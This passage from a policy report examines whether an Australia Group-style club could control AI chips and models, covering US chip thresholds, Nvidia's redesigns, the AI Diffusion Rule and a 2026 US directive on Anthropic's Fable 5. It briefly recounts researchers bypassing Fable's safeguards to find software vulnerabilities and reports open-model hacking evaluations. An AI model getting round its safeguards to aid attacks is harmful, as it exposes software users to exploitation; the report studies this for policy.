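Taiwan is the most important of the five for making chips and the hardest to admit. It belongs to none of the four export control regimes. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it cannot meet the Australia Group's conditions. The Group has dealt with Taiwan only through outreach missions to Taipei in 2014 and 2016.

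A new club could avoid this problem by admitting "participants" instead of states. The European Union already takes part in the Australia Group with full voting rights, and Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory. China would still object, and some members might fear its reaction, which is one reason to keep the founding group small.

Taiwan could also follow the club's rules without joining, as Kazakhstan does with the Australia Group's, and would not need the members' approval. But it would have no vote, and Brockmann describes the promised benefits as vague. This would be a strange arrangement for the government with authority over most of the world's AI chip production, since its licensing officers might not learn which buyers the members had turned down.

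The United States has so far dealt with the problem by regulating Taiwanese companies directly. Its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, and foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. TSMC therefore has to screen its customers for the US government, whether or not Taiwan's government has agreed to a common policy.

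### Where the chips go next

The US export rule that took effect in November 2023 is the best evidence of what a club of producers would miss. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies in third countries, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Renting access to such chips remained legal because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

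The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre can supply companies from China and the other covered countries with up to 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power, before the licence requirement applies. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 1/26,000 of the world's AI computing power.

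Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large job between two buildings. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators.

Data centres already supplying such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright.

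The rule requires chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or parent companies in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Gulf states are not among the five, but the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

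None of the five countries belongs to the Australia Group, and only Brazil belongs to any of the other regimes. The Australia Group sent outreach missions to four of the five (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) between 2012 and 2015, but none of the four has formally agreed to follow its rules.

Weak controls do not fully explain why some countries remain outside the Australia Group. Singapore has adopted the Group's control lists, and Brockmann considers it well placed to apply for membership, but it may see little to gain from joining.

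An AI club would need these countries to do more than copy its control lists. The producers can refuse to ship chips, but they rely on the host government to inspect a data centre, compel its owner to name its customers or prosecute a reseller. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, because a country could build secret data centres or spread a training run over several sites. Tracking would only partly reduce the reliance on host governments, since it might show the producers where a chip was but not necessarily who was renting it.

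The United States requires exporters, foundries and data centres to trace even the indirect owners of their customers. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after the Bureau released it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

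A club could instead offer to extend the exemption for American companies to companies from any country with effective controls. At present a Malaysian data-centre operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one, so the offer would give Malaysia a commercial reason to join. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want large numbers of chips for their own data centres, might find it even more attractive.

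Every host country that joined as a full member would also gain a say over the control list, and most would benefit from looser controls. The club could limit their influence by letting the producers write the list and giving host countries easier access to chips in return for enforcing it. But developing countries already complain that export control regimes are self-selected groups whose rules affect everyone else. Under this arrangement, Malaysia and Brazil would have to hold their own companies to rules that neither country helped write.

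## Can a common list define which AI chips to control?

A common list can define AI chips clearly enough for exporters to tell which sales need a licence, but keeping the definition useful is much harder. The United States has controlled AI chips by their performance since October 2022, and Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just outside the limits. A group of countries that revised its list on the Australia Group's timetable would probably have responded more slowly than the United States did alone.

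### What makes a list entry workable

The Australia Group's precursor list includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can also be used to make mustard gas. The entry gives the chemical's name and registry number, so a laboratory can settle any dispute about whether a shipment contains it. The entry will not go out of date, because the danger comes from the molecule itself. A supplier who altered the molecule to escape the list would be selling a different chemical, which a weapons programme might not be able to use.

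Some of the Group's other entries rely on thresholds. For example, members control chemical reactors with an internal volume between 100 and 20,000 litres if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of a corrosion-resistant material such as glass, tantalum or certain nickel alloys. Such limits become outdated slowly because the chemistry stays the same.

An AI chip does the same kind of arithmetic as the graphics processor in a gaming computer, only faster, so a list has to draw a line at some speed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts measurability among the main advantages of regulating computing power, because the number of operations is a rough proxy for what an AI system can do. But the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, and a fixed threshold soon stops separating exceptional hardware from ordinary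 hardware. Buyers can also link many weaker chips to do the work of a few strong ones. Ansari points out that export controls alone give governments no way to prevent this.

### How the United States measures a chip

The US control list uses two measures for AI chips. One is total processing performance (TPP), which the November 2026 rule also adds up across whole data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

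TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in running a neural network. Datasheets usually count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the datasheet by the number of bits in each input. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

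Manufacturers often advertise a speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data. The formula uses the lower "dense" speed instead of this "sparse" one.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its area is measured in square millimetres and includes only processing silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this measure to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips.

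The thresholds date from that 2023 rule and are still in force. A chip falls into a tier if it meets both conditions in any row:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The upper tier covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and the lower tier covers weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send lower-tier chips to China after notifying the Bureau, which had 25 days to object.

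Both tiers exclude any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The Bureau added this exclusion so that the list would not cover more and more consumer chips as they got faster. A chip's legal status, unlike that of thiodiglycol, can therefore depend partly on how the seller advertises it.

The entry is fairly well drafted. Companies complained that the 2022 version allowed several ways of calculating a chip's performance, and the Bureau agreed and rewrote the technical notes. A common list would need at least this much precision, since dozens of licensing offices would have to reach the same answer. They would also have to trust the manufacturers, because the calculation starts from the highest speed the manufacturer claims, which nobody can confirm by looking at the chip.

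### Two chips on either side of the line

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the upper threshold. The die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. The H100 would be in the upper tier on either measure.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, uses the same die with much less of its computing capacity available. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which works out to a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9.

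The H20 is clearly below the upper tier but only just below the lower one. One row of the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32 points, or a little over 1%. The other row starts at a density of 3.2. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* describes Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures with the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2.

The density measure made pooling chips expensive, though still possible. A buyer needs almost seven H20s, each with a full-size die, to match the peak computing performance of one H100.

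### Rule and redesign since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which targeted China's military modernisation, required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP formula and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

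Nvidia kept its chips' processing performance but slowed the connection between them. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence. The Bureau later concluded that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

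The Bureau's revision, issued in October 2023, took effect on 17 November. It dropped the condition on connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their TPP alone. But Nvidia already had samples of the H20, L20 and L2, according to SemiAnalysis, which expected mass production within a month. TweakTown later put mass production of the H20 in the second quarter of 2024. Because the rule no longer covered connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 a faster link. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the link at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the A800's.

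The H20 also showed that the list failed to account for memory speed. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, more than the H100's. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new China chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The Bureau had chosen its measures with training in mind, and the H20 scored low on them.

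In April 2025 the US government closed the gap without changing the list by sending Nvidia an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a published rule. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

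The next decision concerned the H200, a much stronger chip with the same processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now review applications for China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number of units it has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

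| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link (GB/s) | Memory (TB/s) | First main US restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 letter |
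| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Over the limit at launch; case by case since January 2026 |

The H200's processing figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The TPP and density columns use the current formulas for all six chips.

Officials seem to have set the January 2026 limits to fit particular products. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just under both limits. One government can set limits to fit the chips it has decided to sell, but in a multilateral group, every member with a chip company would have a reason to ask for limits just above its own company's best product.

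### Earlier limits on computers

Governments faced this problem with computers during the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Wolf and Weinstein take as the precedent for their regime, set performance limits and relaxed them several times as faster machines became common in offices. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over this approach in 1996. Performance was then measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

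The United States used the same unit for its own licensing. In 1996 a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia could get a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. Apple later advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer by saying that the US government had classified it as a weapon. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 level.

The unit then became obsolete, partly because buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed controlled machines. In December 2005 Wassenaar's members agreed to replace it with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops, which are trillions of calculations per second adjusted for the type of processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the new formula into US law the following April. The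 limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006, 29 in 2018 and 70 in 2023, a 93-fold increase in 17 years.

A consensus body can maintain a performance threshold for decades. But most past revisions raised the limit, which lets companies sell more and is relatively easy to agree on. Controls on AI chips would also need revisions that lower the limit to cover redesigned chips that companies are already selling.

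An AI club also could not simply reuse Wassenaar's computer entry. The entry's measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientists use to simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion. Developers train AI models mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and a chip can be excellent at this but poor at 64-bit work.

### How fast a club could revise its list

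The United States needed no other country's consent to change its chip limits, but it still took 11 months to respond to the A800 and about 17 to respond to the H20, counting from the first reports of each chip.

The Australia Group meets twice a year and has a silence procedure for changes between meetings. Members can take longer to put a change into their own law than to agree on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted Wassenaar's December 2017 changes in October 2018, and it did not adopt some of the December 2021 changes until February 2023. Both sets revised the computer entry.

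Suppose a redesigned chip goes on sale a month after an annual plenary, and members agree at the next one, 11 months later, to control it. If they then need 14 months to change their laws, as the United States did after December 2021, the chip will have been on sale for more than two years. Nvidia now releases a new or substantially upgraded data-centre chip about once a year, so by then it would probably have replaced the controlled chip twice.

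A silence procedure could save most of the first 11 months but none of the 14 that follow. To shorten those 14 months, members would need laws that adopt changes to the common list automatically or let a minister adopt them by order.

Delay also gives buyers time to stockpile. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers build up stocks of key parts. Stockpiled chips do not always lose their value as quickly as Belfield expects. Allen and Goldston report that DeepSeek released a leading open-weight model in May 2024, reportedly trained on A100s it had stockpiled before they came under control in October 2022, 19 months earlier. The Australia Group keeps its deliberations confidential, which helps limit advance warning, but governments can hardly set a chip threshold without consulting chip companies.

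### Ways to keep the list up to date

One remedy is a threshold that changes automatically, and US rules already contain a small example. A foundry can rebut the presumption that it is making a restricted data-centre chip by, for instance, showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 version of the rule raised this figure to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no separate figure for 2028. These limits leave room for ordinary processors to grow but stay far below the frontier. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as chips of the H100's generation.

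A club could also tie its limit to the market, for instance by setting it at a fixed fraction of the performance of the best chip on general sale. This makes sense if members want to keep a lead over a rival, because the limit can rise as the best chips improve and still preserve the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision in roughly these terms, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But a rising limit doesn't work if members want to keep a dangerous capability away from careless users. A group of chips that could train a dangerous model in 2024 can still do so when faster chips exist, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The Australia Group has this second purpose, so a club that copied it would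 have good reason to keep its limit fixed and accept that it would cover more ordinary hardware every year.

A threshold that updates by formula suits a consensus body because members have to agree only once. They would have to settle the formula, choose who does the measuring, and pass laws that let the threshold change without a new decision. Without a formula, the old threshold stays in place until every member agrees to raise it. Because a fixed threshold covers more chips as chips improve, a member that wants tight controls can get them by blocking any increase. An expiry date would shift power to members that want to sell, because any one of them could block the entry's renewal.

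Standing technical groups would help with the choice of measure. The Australia Group at first called in experts only when a meeting had technical items on its agenda, but Brockmann notes that it now has a permanent body, the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. The United States has technical advisory committees that include industry, and the Bureau worked with them extensively on the 2023 thresholds, but the H20 still appeared within weeks. Better advice might have drawn attention to memory bandwidth sooner, but it could not have stopped a company from designing a chip to stay under a published threshold.

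A technical group would be more useful if members could agree on a range in advance and let the experts move the threshold within it unless a government objected by a deadline. The experts would need to see chip companies' unreleased designs. Many of the people who understand those designs work for the companies, and most of the leading companies are American, so other members might doubt that the experts' advice was neutral.

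Controls on chipmaking equipment avoid some of these problems. The most advanced lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and the previous generation uses 193 nanometres, so no manufacturer can offer a version that falls just outside the controls. This makes wavelength almost as stable a criterion as a chemical's name. The older machines are harder to divide into controlled and uncontrolled, because a factory can print finer lines with them by exposing the same wafer several times.

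Equipment entries also need updating. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted supplies to Chinese factories making advanced chips, which it defined partly as processors at 16 nanometres or below and working memory at 18 nanometres or below. Allen and Goldston note that it changed the definition in December 2024 and again in January 2025. Still, governments have aligned equipment controls without unanimity in any regime. The Bureau's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to the US list to match controls that partner countries had introduced.

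A consensus body could agree more easily on chipmaking equipment than on chips, since few members make the machines and the list would need fewer changes. But equipment controls cannot replace chip controls if members also want to keep finished chips from certain buyers. Nvidia's chips, for example, are made by TSMC in Taiwan, on machines that no member would want to restrict.

The last remedy is the catch-all control, which needs no threshold because it depends on what the exporter knows or is told about the end use. The October 2022 rule included one for items going into supercomputers in China. The April 2025 letter on the H20 shows how quickly a government can act when it does not have to rewrite a list.

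A club's members would first have to agree on which uses to prohibit, since training a large AI model is legal and common. They would then have to warn their exporters about the same buyers at the same time, or a company warned in one country would lose the sale to a competitor in another. According to Allen and Goldston, US allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List, the US list of buyers to whom exports require a licence. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, so exporters could treat a large order as a warning sign, but a buyer could avoid detection by splitting the order among several resellers.

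## Can an AI model be put on a control list?

A government can put an AI model on a control list, and the United States published an entry for model weights in January 2025. The hard part is writing a definition that covers the dangerous models and still covers them as training methods improve. Listing a model cannot undo the release of weights that a developer has already published, and export law does not clearly apply to people who only use a model over a network.

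### Cultures, know-how and software

Since the early 1990s, the Australia Group has controlled things that people can copy. Its pathogen lists cover isolated live cultures of the named organisms, including dried ones, and any material deliberately contaminated with them. They also cover genetic elements, such as plasmids, carrying the sequences that make a listed organism dangerous, but they exempt vaccines. The entries for organisms set no minimum quantity, because a laboratory can grow a few cells into as many as it wants.

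Members also control technology and software connected with the listed items. Technology here means specific information, whether someone sends it as a file or teaches it to another person. The controls exempt information in the public domain, meaning anything already available without restrictions on sharing it further, and basic scientific research, which aims at new knowledge rather than a practical result. They also exempt software that anyone can buy off the shelf and install without help.

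The exemptions are less clear when someone wants to publish a dangerous discovery for the first time. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, and granted one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the next year, partly because it considered making a virus airborne a practical aim rather than basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such work needs a licence. On the Dutch government's reasoning, a company could need a licence to publish a new model's weights, even though those weights would be exempt once online.

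Model weights resemble a pathogen culture more than a chemical because both can be reproduced. Officials can limit how much of a chemical a country receives, since the buyer uses it up, but a copy of the weights works as well as the original, so one copy is enough to supply everyone. Weights are also of little use without chips, just as a culture is of little use without a laboratory. The Australia Group lists fermenters and freeze-drying equipment as well as the organisms, and a similar group for AI could control both the weights and the hardware that runs them.

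The resemblance is weaker when an inspector has to identify the item. A laboratory can sequence a sample to establish that it is anthrax, and the control-list entry covers both natural and modified strains. Training a model a little further changes numbers throughout its file but leaves most of its abilities intact. An inspector with both the original and the retrained file could probably tell that one came from the other. But nobody can yet identify the numbers that enable a model to write attack code the way a geneticist can identify the gene for a toxin.

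Model weights are easier to control than pathogens in one respect. The anthrax bacterium occurs in soil and in dead cattle, so a weapons programme can look for a strain there. A frontier model starts out in the data centres of a single company, which can keep every copy if it wants to and its security is good enough.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, a few days before it left office. Earlier US controls on AI covered chips and chipmaking equipment and targeted a limited set of countries, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The new rule applied worldwide and, for the first time, controlled model weights.

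It sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, where companies could import advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met security requirements.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, where companies needed a licence, advance approval as a trusted buyer, or an exemption for small volumes.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, where the existing restrictions continued.

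The rule also limited where companies could put their computing power. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Under the advance-approval scheme, a company from any Tier 1 country could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

The rule created a new entry for model weights, 4E091, on the US control list. According to JD Supra, it required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if the developer had trained the model with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take a little over three months to perform that many operations.

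According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule included an exception to this requirement that let companies based in the United States and certain partner countries send weights to any destination not under an arms embargo. It also extended the requirement, through a new foreign direct product rule, to some weights that developers abroad had produced on chips made with US technology.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption was sensible, since there is little point in licensing a model when a better one is free. But it also meant that any company in the world could shrink the American control list by releasing a more powerful open-weight model.

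The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with allies. Portugal and Austria, for instance, were in the second of its three country tiers. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had warned that they would lose foreign customers. Most of these complaints were about chips and the ranking of countries, so the control on model weights was dropped without being tested much. A group modelled on the Australia Group would avoid some of the offence to allies, because the Australia Group's common control lists do not rank destinations.

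### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss

The threshold assumed that the most capable models would be the ones trained with the most computation. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Even if the entry for weights had still been in force, Anthropic could have exported most of that year's models without a licence.

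In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Fable and Mythos, the models that worried the US government in June, may well have used more than the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nesov therefore thinks that limits on computation could still work, depending on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and newer methods need about a third as many, a developer would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. On those figures, though, a small further improvement in methods would bring a model as good as Fable 5 under the threshold.

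A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing power gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU AI Act's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. These forecasts may be too high, since Kaplan says public estimates of the computation behind Claude models usually have been. It is still hard to dispute that the number will grow, and Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators must either raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

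Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch about 15 models a year. To apply it, however, governments would need to know the size of the largest run, and companies tend to keep that secret.

They could not work it out from the weights. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is:

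training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the learned numbers in the file, and the tokens are the fragments of text the developer trained the model on. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. An inspector can count the parameters but cannot see how many tokens the developer used, and the formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which is now a large part of training. The list would therefore depend on developers' own records, whereas an official can at least check a chip's model number against a datasheet.

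### The June 2026 directive

The US government did not use a threshold the next time it controlled a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

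At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, the instrument the Commerce Department had used against Nvidia's H20 chip. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

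*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the directive kept nothing in the Amazon report out of foreign attackers' reach, although officials may have feared that a better bypass would unlock much more.

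On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter covered only Mythos 5. For a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could use the other model, which had more safeguards.

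The Department lifted both controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, the letter lifting the controls gave commitments by Anthropic as the reason.

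Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach "volatile". The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reported that allies had meanwhile asked for a "trusted partners" scheme of their own.

### Why nationality was the wrong test

Anthropic, which had no notice, switched off the models for Americans too because it could not tell which of its hundreds of millions of users were American. The directive required it to cut off a French engineer in Texas without permanent residence but allowed it to keep serving an American in Paris. An internet address shows roughly where a user is and a payment card shows where the user banks, but neither shows citizenship.

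With several months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked its users for passports, as a bank does. This would have worked less well for business customers, who build the model into their products and let their staff and clients use it. Anthropic would have had to trust each company to check nationalities. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued the government on 23 June, had employees in Canada.

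The partial exemption for Mythos was easier to manage because its users were a few organisations that the government could approve by name. Licensing a hosted model can probably work at that scale.

A club would be unlikely to adopt the American "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule is unusual. EU law, for example, is mainly concerned with whether technology leaves the EU.

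### Is using a model an export?

A control could apply to a model's weights, its answers or any use of it. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem that prompted the control. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a listed item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all use would also require showing that the developer's filters did not work.

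The case for treating all use as an export is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology alone did not count as releasing it. The government might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay counters that programmers can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs.

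Mayer Brown adds that the letter broke with the Bureau's long-standing advice that remote use is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power. The June letter also used a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict every foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented, because the Commerce Department normally uses such letters for sales to particular buyers.

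The Department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit. Its November rule on data centres addressed remote access in a legally safer way, because it regulates chip shipments. A club that wanted to control hosted models directly would need its members to agree on a new definition of "export" and write it into their laws.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this helps with open weights. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But just holding them in memory would take about 35 H100s, so chip controls still limit who can run the model on their own hardware.

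The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine | 32% | 24% for the previous best open-weight model |
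| Flaws on which it could run code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 for the best closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest closed models |

In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Kimi K3 has since done so, in only one of ten attempts and against a weakly defended network. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying.

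The gap was still large on the hardest task, and ExploitBench is a single test. The evaluators had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would have got less help with hacking than the evaluators did, so the closed models' practical advantage over Kimi K3 may have been smaller for them.

The Australia Group's public-domain exemption would cover Kimi K3, as the Diffusion Rule's exemption for open models would have. A club could drop the exemption and require developers to get a licence before they publish, as the Dutch government demanded of Fouchier. That requirement would bind only developers in member countries, and Woodward and Rogoyski say Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models.

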